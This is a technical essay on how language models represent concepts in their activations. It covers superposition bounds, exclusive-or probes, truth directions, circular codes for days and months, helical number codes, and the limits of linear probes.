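Nonlinear methods need far fewer dimensions than linear ones. Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering long lists that are mostly zeros from few measurements. Its classical results show that on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover every combination of k active concepts out of m exactly. Such methods look for a small set of concepts that explains the whole activation. One version detects the clearest concept, subtracts its contribution, and reads what is left, so the concepts it has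 already found no longer interfere.

Vompa covers the intermediate case, in which readouts are linear but need to work only with high probability for a given selection of concepts and random directions. For 100 active concepts among 100,000, and a tolerance of 0.5, the results compare as follows:

| Readout | Required to work for | Growth in dimensions | Dimensions in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
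| Nonlinear | every combination | k·log(m/k) | about 690 times an unspecified constant |
| Linear | a given combination, with 99% probability | k·log m | 13,400 are enough |
| Linear | every combination | k²·log m | 1.8 million are enough |

With 4,096 dimensions, the random construction guarantees correct readouts for every combination only when at most four concepts are active. A trained model of that size may handle more, because training rewards good predictions on typical text, but readouts that normally work can still fail on unusual combinations. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that an attacker can craft such combinations.

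The bounds allow an enormous number of stored concepts, because m appears only inside a logarithm, but they limit the number that can be active at once much more tightly. They also show that a linear readout can fail to recover concepts that are stored linearly, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a concept is missing from the activations.

Adding a threshold and a ReLU to the readout does not change the lower bound. If interference gives a text without the concept a higher readout than a text with it, no threshold can classify both correctly, and a ReLU cannot fix this because it never reverses the order of two numbers. The filter in the toy model helps because it recovers strengths more accurately for typical texts, but it does not separate more categories in every combination. Vompa concludes that most sparse autoencoders may miss concepts that a model could recover over several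 steps, because they detect each concept with one readout and one threshold.

The bounds also allow storage directions to be far from perpendicular to each other, as long as each concept's readout is nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' storage directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng show this by starting with nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, then adding a multiple of one shared vector to all the storage directions and the same multiple of another shared vector to all the readouts. If the multiple is 3, any two storage directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and each readout has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own concept's storage direction. The readouts still work because the two shared vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the original vectors. But the storage directions and readouts are now about 3.2 times as long, so the readouts also amplify unrelated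 noise by that factor. If storage directions and readouts must have lengths close to 1, this freedom disappears, and with a small tolerance each concept's readout has to point almost the same way as its storage direction.

A layer must also compute new concepts from old ones, which takes more dimensions. Li and colleagues study a layer that detects every pair of active concepts by adding their two readouts and comparing the sum to a threshold. The sum averages 2 if both concepts are active and 1 if only one is. With 100 active concepts among 100,000 and a threshold of 1.5, their leading-order formula gives about 24,500 dimensions to classify every pair correctly. Raising the threshold to 1.56 reduces this to about 19,300, because pairs with one active concept vastly outnumber pairs with two.

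### Concepts that occur together

The √(k/d) formula assumes that overlaps are unrelated to meaning. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested this by training the same kind of toy network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Words that occurred together got overlapping directions, so "December" helped the network recover "Christmas", an effect the researchers call constructive interference. It was most prominent when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, as language model training commonly does. The networks still used a ReLU to suppress false detections.

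Small systematic overlaps matter because they do not cancel. If ten of the 100 active concepts each have an overlap of 0.03 with "Christmas", they raise its readout by 0.3. The readout for a passage about a snowy December without Christmas would then exceed the threshold of 0.5 in about 10 per cent of cases. In a passage about Christmas, the same shift makes a miss less likely. Correlated interference acts as an offset that depends on the topic, which helps on ordinary text but hurts on unusual combinations such as Christmas in July.

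### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Interference can also be meaningful, which can make it unclear what the concepts are. Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment in which a model stores a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions. Fifty nearly perpendicular directions stand for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and each animal's vector is a particular mixture of them. Some later components of the model read along the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read along the size direction, which also represents the size of houses and economies.

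In a version with two attributes, let size be (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and "bear" (0.8, 0.6). The activation (0.8, 0.6) is one unit of "bear", and it is also 0.8 units of size plus 0.6 units of furriness. All three readouts are correct, but multiplying each direction by its readout and adding the results gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the actual activation. In the full example, linear readouts exist for all 1,050 concepts, and either list alone can rebuild the activation, but additive composition fails for the two lists together. Halving every strength would correct the sum, but the strengths would then no longer match what the later components read.

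Describing the model only in terms of attributes, or only in terms of animals, makes part of it look needlessly complicated. A single lookup of "elephant" becomes a combination of fifty inputs if we use only attributes, and a component that reads size has a thousand inputs if we use only animals.

The elephant direction would matter to any component that uses it, even if the attributes are the real concepts here and "elephant" is only a name for a common mixture of them. If an animal is nothing but its attributes, the model can't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. But the model could also give each animal an additional label in fifty further dimensions. Animals with the same attributes would then remain distinct, and some components would still read whole animals while others read attributes.

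*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* seems to offer a way to choose, since its theorem singles out one efficient list. If texts mention only a few animals at a time, in all combinations, the theorem selects the animal list. Although the attribute list is shorter, describing a text with it takes far more than twice as many entries. Some evidence suggests that such lists are stable. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 directions on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the directions found by an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 directions had a match in every larger autoencoder.

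However, an efficient description of the activations may not match what the model computes with. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which its computations use. In the thought experiment, a sparse autoencoder could recover all thousand animals and still have no dictionary entry for size, even though part of the model uses it. Whether the animals or the attributes count as the concept directions therefore depends on which later component one is trying to explain.

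## Why probes can also find the exclusive-or of two attributes

Linear probes can succeed on combinations of attributes that no later component seems to need. The best-studied case is the exclusive-or, which is true when an item has exactly one of two attributes. It appeared earlier, in word statistics, as the product coordinate that distorted the parallelogram. Its presence in language models raises doubts about what a successful probe means.

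### Opposite corners of a square

Let a₁ and a₂ be +1 if an item has the first or second attribute and −1 if it lacks it. If activations are exactly additive and free of noise, then

h = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂

The four combinations are the corners of a parallelogram. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors and we measure from the offset b. The readout with weights v₁ + v₂ is then 2 if both attributes are present, 0 if only one is, and −2 if neither is. A threshold of 1 detects "and", and a threshold of −1 detects "or". Each threshold separates one corner from the other three, but the exclusive-or would need a line that separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

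No weights can achieve this, because for any w

w·h(both) + w·h(neither) = 2w·b = w·h(only first) + w·h(only second)

Because the two sums are equal, no threshold can have the two combinations with exactly one attribute above it and the other two not. If one did, the sum on the right would be more than twice the threshold and the sum on the left would not. Truth could not be read out before normalisation in the one-layer transformer for the same reason. The best a probe can do is detect "or", which gives the right answer for three of the four combinations. If all four are equally common, a probe for the exclusive-or therefore has to beat 75 per cent accuracy, not 50.

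Even "and" is linearly separable only if the items stay close to the corners of the square formed by the two attributes. If both attributes vary evenly between 0 and 1 and count as present above 0.5, the items that have both fill a quarter of the square, and the best diagonal line misclassifies 8 per cent of all items.

### A small component outside the plane

Real activations need not be exactly additive. A more general formula is

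h = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₁a₂v₃ + noise

The product a₁a₂ is −1 if exactly one attribute is present and +1 otherwise. Any four category averages fit this formula, because v₃ is whatever the additive part leaves over:

v₃ = ¼·[h(both) + h(neither) − h(only first) − h(only second)]

Exact additivity would require v₃ to be zero in every coordinate, which would be a remarkable coincidence in a trained network.

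Let c be the length of the part of v₃ that is perpendicular to both v₁ and v₂. A readout along this part averages +c for two of the combinations and −c for the two with exactly one attribute. With the threshold at zero and normal noise of standard deviation σ,

error = Φ(−c/σ)

If c is 0.1 and σ is 0.05, the error is 2.3 per cent. The component is a tenth as long as v₁ and contributes 1 per cent as much variance, since variance is proportional to the square of the length. If c is 0.2, the error falls to 0.003 per cent. A nearly perfect probe therefore shows that the component is large compared with the noise along one direction, but the component may still be tiny compared with those of the attributes.

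The part of v₃ that lies in the plane of v₁ and v₂ does not help in the same way. If the first attribute only shortened the displacement for the second, the four averages would form a trapezium. As with a square, no linear boundary can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. The displacement also has to turn slightly out of the plane to make the pairs separable.

### Alice, Bob and "not"

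In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tested a suggestion that language models represent exclusive-ors even when they have no obvious use for them, expecting to refute it. He used LLaMA-2-13B and the city statements from *The Geometry of Truth*, which include 1,500 such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and 1,500 negated ones. He put "Alice:" before half of the statements and "Bob:" before the rest, so each statement had three attributes: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true.

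Marks recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 14 and fitted probes to 80 per cent of the statements. On the remaining 20 per cent, the probes for exclusive-ors were perfect or nearly perfect, even for the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not", which has no natural meaning. He also subtracted the negated statements' average activation from the negated statements, and likewise for the ordinary statements. This removes the displacement for "not" but leaves the product component, and probes could still read the exclusive-ors involving "not". The results were similar for random text that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

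Marks then shuffled the weights within each of the model's matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but preserves their distribution. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but a probe for their exclusive-or no longer beat the 75 per cent accuracy that "or" achieves.

An attempt to repeat the finding on a different model was less successful. The first attribute was whether an Amazon review had the prefix "Alice" or "Bob", and the second was whether the review was positive. Probes were right more than 90 per cent of the time for each attribute but at most 75 per cent for the exclusive-or, so they may have detected only "or". The researcher described this result as preliminary, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or the attributes.

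### How many labellings a flat boundary can produce

Marks fitted his probes to 2,400 statements in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Accuracy on those 2,400 would have meant nothing, for a reason that Thomas Cover worked out in 1965. Take p points in general position, which excludes coincidences such as three points on a line. A readout with n adjustable numbers, counting the threshold, can produce

2·[C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, n−1)]

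of the 2ᵖ possible labellings, where C(p−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from p − 1.

In a plane, a readout has two weights and a threshold, so n is 3. For the four corners of a square, the formula gives 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings, all except the exclusive-or and its opposite. A third dimension raises n to 4 and the count to 16, so once the product component exists, a probe can find any combination of the two attributes.

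In LLaMA-2-13B, n is 5,121, and a readout can produce every labelling of up to 5,121 points. The notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give an approximation for larger sets, in which the share of labellings that a flat boundary can produce is about

Φ((2n − p)/√p)

This share is 99 per cent for 10,000 points, 50 per cent for 10,242 and 0.6 per cent for 10,500. A probe could therefore have fitted Marks's 2,400 training statements perfectly even if he had labelled them by tossing a coin, but it would then have been right only about half the time on new statements. His near-perfect scores came from statements the probes had not seen, so Cover's result does not explain them.

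The held-out scores had a different flaw. Some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50 per cent for truth, which should not happen if the training and test statements are independent. When readers questioned these scores, Marks attributed them to how he had split a balanced dataset. For example, if ten statements mention India and five are true, the training set might get all five true ones and three false ones, leaving two false ones for the test set. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth then gets both wrong. This flaw lowers scores, so it cannot explain the near-perfect ones, but it makes the low scores from the shuffled network harder to interpret.

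Choosing the best layer, by contrast, inflates the score. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports a held-out ranking score of 0.938 for a single truth axis at the best layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. In the study's permutation test, which accounts for the choice of layer, chance alone gave an average of 0.588 instead of 0.5.

### Where the product component could come from

One explanation is interference during computation. An attention component has a fixed total weight to distribute over earlier tokens, so if it copies information from both "Alice" and "not", it copies less from each when both are present. Many components contribute to each attribute, and this competition affects them unequally, so the displacement for "not" changes direction slightly when "Alice" is present. If this explanation is right, faint exclusive-ors should appear even in a hand-built network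 that doesn't use them, and those for combinations of three or more attributes should be fainter still.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found a simple version of this in a small trained network and offered it as an answer to Marks. The network received 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and had to output the "and" of every pair using one layer of 1,000 neurons. Typically each neuron gave every input a weight of either about 0.1 or about −0.25, in no discernible pattern. For any two inputs there are thus four kinds of neuron. With a bias of 0.05 and a ReLU, and ignoring the other inputs, their outputs are:

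| Active inputs | Weights 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding 6.67 times each of the two middle kinds and subtracting 13.33 times the last kind gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four combinations of the two inputs. This is the exclusive-or, even though the model was trained only to compute "and". The weight vector for this readout is about 2.4 times as long as the one Newgas gives for detecting a single input, so it amplifies noise more. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights will therefore usually learn to detect a single input rather than the exclusive-or.

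The readouts followed a similar pattern when Newgas fixed the first layer at random values. This seems to conflict with the failure in the shuffled LLaMA, but random layers may make the exclusive-or readable only under some conditions. In a small simulation with ten random feed-forward networks, it became readable only when the input contained many copies of each attribute. Shuffling may have destroyed that redundancy, or a faint component may have been present that 2,400 examples were too few to find.

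Marks leaned towards another explanation, in which the probe combines many other attributes. Detecting "Michael" and "Jordan" together is useful to a model because the pair names a particular person. A component that responds only when both are present lets a probe read their exclusive-or, because the exclusive-or is "or" minus the cases of "both". Detecting "Alice" and "not" together has no such use, but many other learned attributes may correlate weakly with their joint presence. If each contributed a component with c/σ = 0.2, a probe using only one would be wrong 42 per cent of the time. Combining a hundred of them with independent noise would raise c/σ to 2 and reduce the error to 2.3 per cent. This explanation fits the failure after shuffling, and predicts that removing the other attributes would gradually weaken the exclusive-or. Marks still found it surprising that so many attributes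 would correlate with an arbitrary pair.

A third possibility is that the model computes combinations in advance. Early layers cannot receive information from later ones, so it might help to compute many combinations early and let the later layers use those relevant to the text. Combinations with "not" are plausible candidates because negation reverses the truth of a claim. If this is right, erasing the directions for these combinations should worsen the model's performance on some texts, particularly where it has to learn a new task from the prompt, and compressing the model should remove the combinations it rarely uses.

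A model cannot precompute every combination of attributes, because twenty attributes form 190 pairs but more than a million combinations of two or more. The hypothesis that models precompute only pairs of prominent attributes avoids this problem, and would also explain why probes can read some exclusive-ors and not others.

### Why probes still work on new data

Directions of this kind ought to prevent probes from generalising. Suppose a researcher fits a probe for the first attribute to items that all lack the second. Then a₂ is −1 throughout, and the formula becomes

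h = b − v₂ + a₁(v₁ − v₃) + noise

The difference of means points along v₁ − v₃, and a researcher cannot tell from the data that this direction is a mixture. For items that have the second attribute, the displacement is proportional to v₁ + v₃. If the three vectors are perpendicular and v₁ and v₃ are equally long, the readout is perpendicular to this new displacement, and the probe does no better than guessing. The second attribute never varied in the training data, so ordinary correlations between attributes cannot explain the failure. To rule it out, a researcher would have to vary every attribute that the model represents.

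Yet probes often do generalise. In Marks's data, a truth probe fitted to statements that began with "Alice" worked well on those that began with "Bob". The usual reply is that exclusive-or directions carry little variation. With v₁ of length 1, v₃ of length c and noise of 0.5 in every direction, the errors are:

| Length c of the product component | Error where the second attribute is absent, as in training | Error where it is present |
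|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 2 | almost 0 | 99.6% |

A product component a tenth as long as v₁ does almost no harm, although a probe trained to detect it could still do so if the noise along its direction were low enough. Among the directions along which Marks's activations varied most, "not" lined up with the first and "Alice" with the third, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth onwards. The table also shows that a longer product component improves accuracy on data like the training set but greatly reduces it on other data, so high accuracy on the first kind doesn't mean the probe will work on the second.

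### Truth and negation

The exclusive-or of truth and "not" does carry a lot of variation, and Marks's truth probes transferred poorly from ordinary statements to negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such failures with a formula for activations in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B:

h = average for the topic and sentence type + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

Here τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is the component for the product τp. A readout along t_P classified affirmative statements well but got nearly all negated ones wrong. A probe fitted only to affirmative statements learns a mixture of t_G and t_P. Bürger and colleagues found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B. True and false numerical comparisons, such as "Fifty-one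 is smaller than sixty-two", separated only along t_G.

The size of the product component depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured it in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10 per cent. At layer 12 they explained about 33 per cent each, and by the middle layers t_G dominated. The table's c therefore falls from about 2 at layer 7 to 1 at layer 12 and then below 1. Consistent with this, a probe fitted to affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 had a ranking score of nearly 1 on new affirmative statements and nearly 0 on negated ones, and in the middle layers it began to work on both.

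The product τp, which early probes track, is +1 if the claim without "not" is correct and −1 if it is false. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, but its τp is −1 because the claim inside it, that Paris is in Australia, is false. Poulis and colleagues conclude that these probes mainly capture whether a sentence is negated, but this is too loose, because the probes were fitted only on affirmative statements and still separated true from false. The layers may first represent whether city and country belong together and only later take account of "not". If so, the early direction is the basic one, and the model derives truth from it by an exclusive-or with negation.

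Each of the three attributes is the exclusive-or of the other two (or its opposite), so the algebra alone can't show which one is derived. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found all three in layer 16 of Llama-2-7b with a method that does not use truth labels. They compared four versions of each city statement, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and looked for directions along which the versions differed most consistently. The first direction separated true from false statements, the second separated statements naming the right country from those naming the wrong one, and the third separated negated from affirmative statements. The three directions were perpendicular.

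The amount of variance a direction explains does not show whether it is a by-product either. *Representation biases* reports that the networks of Lampinen and colleagues computed an easy attribute and an exclusive-or of four inputs equally well, but the easy attribute explained more than 50 per cent of the variance and the exclusive-or only about 5 per cent. Some of the remaining variance comes from intermediate results, which depend on whether a network computes an exclusive-or as "or, except when both are present" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The easy attribute has an advantage even before training, because a probe could read it from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Similarly, "Alice" and "not" remained readable after Marks had shuffled the weights.

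## Concepts that one direction does not capture

Probes can find a direction for an exclusive-or that the model may never use. Conversely, models use some concepts that have no single direction, and the days of the week are the best-studied example.

### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, looked for such concepts in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open models from 2019 and 2023. They grouped sparse autoencoder directions with high cosine similarity and plotted the part of each activation that a group rebuilds. In both models, one group placed the seven days in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. On an ideal circle of radius 1, the days have these positions:

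| Day | Position | Displacement to the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | (−0.38, 0.78) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.85, 0.19) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.68, −0.54) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (0, −0.87) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | (0.68, −0.54) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.85, 0.19) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | (0.38, 0.78) |

One readout is enough to identify Monday. With weights (1, 0), Monday has a value of 1, Tuesday and Sunday have 0.62, and the other days are below zero, so a threshold of 0.81 separates Monday from the rest. The gap is narrow, however, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 along the readout puts about 3 per cent of Mondays below the threshold. Twelve months on the same circle lie closer together, so the same noise puts 25 per cent of the examples of a given month below its threshold.

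No single vector represents "the day after". The seven displacements in the table point in seven directions and add up to zero, so averaging them leaves nothing. Adding Monday's displacement to Friday gives (−1.28, 0.35), and the nearest day to that point is Thursday. What does work from every starting day is a rotation by a seventh of a turn:

next day = (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y)

This is a linear map, the same for all seven days, but it is a matrix and not a displacement.

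Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly. In the two better models, the researchers moved the activation for the day or month to another point on the circle and replaced everything else in it with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answers depended mainly on the angle.

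It is less clear that the space between two days means anything. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, which suggested that the angle might also represent the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved a day about as much as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of when a train leaves by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the plane of the circle, along the difference between "late" and "early", moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. So the time of day seems to have an ordinary direction of its own.

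Activations also stayed out of the gaps between days when the day was uncertain. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", they moved towards the centre of the circle as the two days became equally likely, but stayed in line with one of them. These results fit seven separate points better than a continuous ring. However, days are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

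### Numbers on a spiral

Numbers combine a circle with a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models place numbers on a generalised helix, a spiral that can wind around several circles at once. Lee and colleagues list the models as GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. A version with a single circle of period 10 puts the number a at

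(a/50, cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10))

The first coordinate grows with the number, and the other two depend only on its last digit. So 7 and 17 have the same position on the circle but different heights.

Noise is a good reason to represent a number by both its height and its position on the circle. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2 in each coordinate, telling 7 from 8 by height alone fails in 48 per cent of cases, because their heights differ by only 0.02. On the circle they are 0.62 apart, so the error rate falls to 6 per cent. A coordinate that is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones would separate them almost perfectly.

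To add two numbers, a model has to add their angles, which requires multiplication:

cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models combine the spirals for a and b into the spiral for a + b. Their interventions provide evidence that the spiral plays a causal role in addition and subtraction.

The same mechanism handles calendar questions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model output "February" about as reliably as it answers such questions without the intervention. Copying in the other direction, from a months question into an addition problem, produced the expected sum, or that sum plus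 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month.

The addition takes place in layer 18, mostly in 28 neurons. They form groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, and no group has a period of 7 or 12. Switching off these 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off only the two neurons for odd and even sums moved probability to the neighbouring answers, as expected if the short periods protect against noise.

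This narrows Engels and colleagues' conclusion that the circles are the basic unit of the calculation. Their interventions changed the representation of the day or month word in early layers, so they show that the model uses the circle to identify which day or month is in the question. At the last token, where the model computes the sum, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

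### Codes that a flat boundary cannot read

Circles and spirals take up several dimensions, but readouts still work on them. Some codes are non-linear in a stronger sense. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports one in recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps one running activation. The researchers trained these networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30.

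Decimal numbers work in a similar way. Multiplying the first digit of a sequence by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, then adding the results, turns 3, 1, 4 into 3.14. Rounding down gives the first digit, but finding the second requires subtracting the 3 first. No single threshold can separate the sequences whose second digit is 1 from the rest, because 3.5 lies between 3.1 and 4.1. In the small networks, each token has a direction, and the length of its vector encodes its position in the sequence.

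In networks with 64 coordinates, Csordás and colleagues could replace one token with another 87 per cent of the time by adding the difference between the two tokens' vectors, scaled for the position. Interventions that assumed a separate subspace for each position never worked, and those that assumed one for each pair of neighbouring tokens worked 1 per cent of the time. Networks with 512 or more coordinates did have a subspace for each position. The smaller networks may have had too few coordinates for this, since 30 tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations. Even non-linear probes could not decode the whole sequence at once. The study did not test transformers. This way of storing tokens suits tasks where a network needs its items in a fixed order.

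In a simpler case, from a 2026 puzzle for interpretability students, a small network detects eight attributes of a short text, such as whether it mentions food or a country. Linear probes on a 64-dimensional layer had ranking scores above 0.99 for seven of the attributes. The linear probe for "country" scored 0.487, no better than guessing, while a small non-linear probe scored 0.987.

The network stores "country" on the same axis as "food". Simplified, the readout for food has these values:

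| Text mentions | Readout |
|---|---|
| Neither | −2 |
| A country only | −0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 |
| Food only | 2 |

The sign of the readout shows whether the text mentions food, and a value near zero shows that it mentions a country. Texts with and without a country both average zero, so the difference of means is zero. Squaring the readout separates the two groups, and in the real network the squared readout had a ranking score of 0.976. Because a puzzle is bound to contain something unusual, this example is weak evidence of how often such codes occur. It does show that a linear probe can perform at chance on an attribute that the network later uses. The network's own answers were more than 95 per cent accurate, and its last step is a linear readout for each attribute, so "country" had a direction by the end of the network, though not in this layer.

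These codes break different parts of the linear hypothesis:

| Arrangement | Can a readout and one threshold find a value? | Is the displacement constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Circle of days | Yes, for each day | No, the next day is a rotation |
| Spiral of numbers | Yes, for size or last digit | No, adding 1 is a rotation and a step up |
| Magnitude code | Only for the largest component | Yes, for a given position and pair of tokens |
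| Two attributes on one axis | Yes for food, no for country | No, adding a country moves the readout up or down |

In the magnitude code, swapping one token for another shifts the representation by a constant displacement, which is why the intervention worked, but most tokens cannot be read out linearly. This is the reverse of the circle, where each value can be read out linearly but the displacement needed to change it depends on the starting value.

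### Why the arrangements are curved

Placing a concept's values on a curve instead of a straight line makes more readouts possible, according to Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. For example, let z be a year of the twentieth century, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the years lie on a straight line, a single threshold can separate early years from late ones but cannot pick out the middle years. If they have the coordinates (z, z²), subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives z − z², which is 0.25 in the middle and 0 at both ends, so a threshold of 0.2 picks out the middle years.

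If the days of the week lie on a flat circle, a linear boundary can separate the weekend from the working week, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. By Cover's formula, linear boundaries can produce 44 of the 128 possible divisions. If the circle bends enough for the seven days to span six dimensions, they can produce all 128. Modell and colleagues' working hypothesis is that models arrange concepts to allow many such divisions, because each layer starts by applying linear maps.

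Karkada and colleagues derive the curves from word statistics instead. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, every row of the co-occurrence table is the previous row shifted by one place. Waves are the patterns that suit such a table, since shifting a wave by a month gives a mixture of a sine and a cosine with the same period. The patterns therefore come in pairs of equal strength, and the pair with one cycle a year places month m at

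(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

which is a circle. Further pairs, with two or more cycles a year, add ripples in other dimensions. Suppose that co-occurrence fades exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 for every half-year. The circles for one, two and three cycles a year then have radii in the proportion 1 to 0.52 to 0.35, roughly. A plot of the two strongest components shows a plain circle because it leaves out the ripples.

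The evidence better supports the statistical account of where the curves come from, because the same shapes appear in static word vectors, which have no later layers to benefit from extra readouts. But the curves may still be useful to a transformer.

Modell and colleagues also prove that if the cosine between nearby values depends only on how far apart they are, length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept. For dates in an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors, the correlation between the two was 0.97. For years in GPT-2, the relationship failed on an ordinary timeline, but the correlation was 0.99 on a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of the model's release. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 takes up 4.6 times as much of the curve as the one from 1900 to 1910. The researchers chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so it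 needs testing on other models. If it holds, it also violates the assumption that only the gap between two years matters.

### Directions that change with the setting

Other concepts have a direction in every setting, but the direction differs between settings, as it does for truth in ordinary and negated statements. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) found the same for the relation between an item and its category, such as Tokyo and Japan or Japan and Eastern Asia. They fitted a separate linear map for each of five domains and each level of the hierarchy, then used the maps to calculate a direction for every category. To test whether the maps generalise, they fitted the maps for places using Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

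In Llama 3.1 8B, the highest readout belonged to the correct category 75 per cent of the time. Subtracting one category's direction and adding another's made the new category more likely than the old one in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 0.14 per cent for random directions of the same length. Places, people and organisms occupied different subspaces, so there is no universal direction for belonging to a category, although the arrangement inside each subspace was similar.

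Further training can also change a concept's direction. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In both, a readout separated 200 reasoning questions from 200 factual ones with a ranking score of 1.00, but the cosine between the two models' difference-of-means directions averaged only 0.45. A classifier given only the questions' words scored 0.99, so the direction may reflect vocabulary more than reasoning.

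Two directions with a cosine of 0.45 are still clearly related, since random directions in this model's 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03. If noise is equal in all directions and the displacement keeps its length, the old readout captures 45 per cent of the displacement. With the threshold readjusted, an error rate of 0.003 per cent would rise to 3.6 per cent, which would be a serious loss for a monitor that watches for rare events.

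Context often shifts all of a concept's categories by the same offset without changing the directions between them. Gupta and colleagues took nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day of the week, and substituted the other six days in turn. On a circle of radius 1, the activations for any one day were typically 0.65 from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. After subtracting the average of the seven versions of each excerpt, the scatter fell to 0.23. Most of the scatter therefore came from offsets that the preceding text had given to all seven days.

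### Subspaces and families of directions

Defenders of the linear hypothesis reply that a circle is linear in the sense that matters, because it lies in a plane that other concepts can leave alone. Engels and colleagues accept this for their own circles. Additive composition then becomes

h = b + p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

where each p is a point in the subspace for one concept. An ordinary concept direction is the special case in which the subspace is a line.

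Saying that the days of the week lie in a subspace means little without further conditions, because any seven points fit into six dimensions. More specific claims could be false, such as that two dimensions are enough, that the plane contains only days, or that moving within it changes only the day. Engels and colleagues also require that no rotation splits the concept into simpler parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or never occur together, as breeds of dog might. They scored 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2 on this condition, and the groups for days, months and years ranked among the top 30. They were unsure why they had found so few other interpretable examples.

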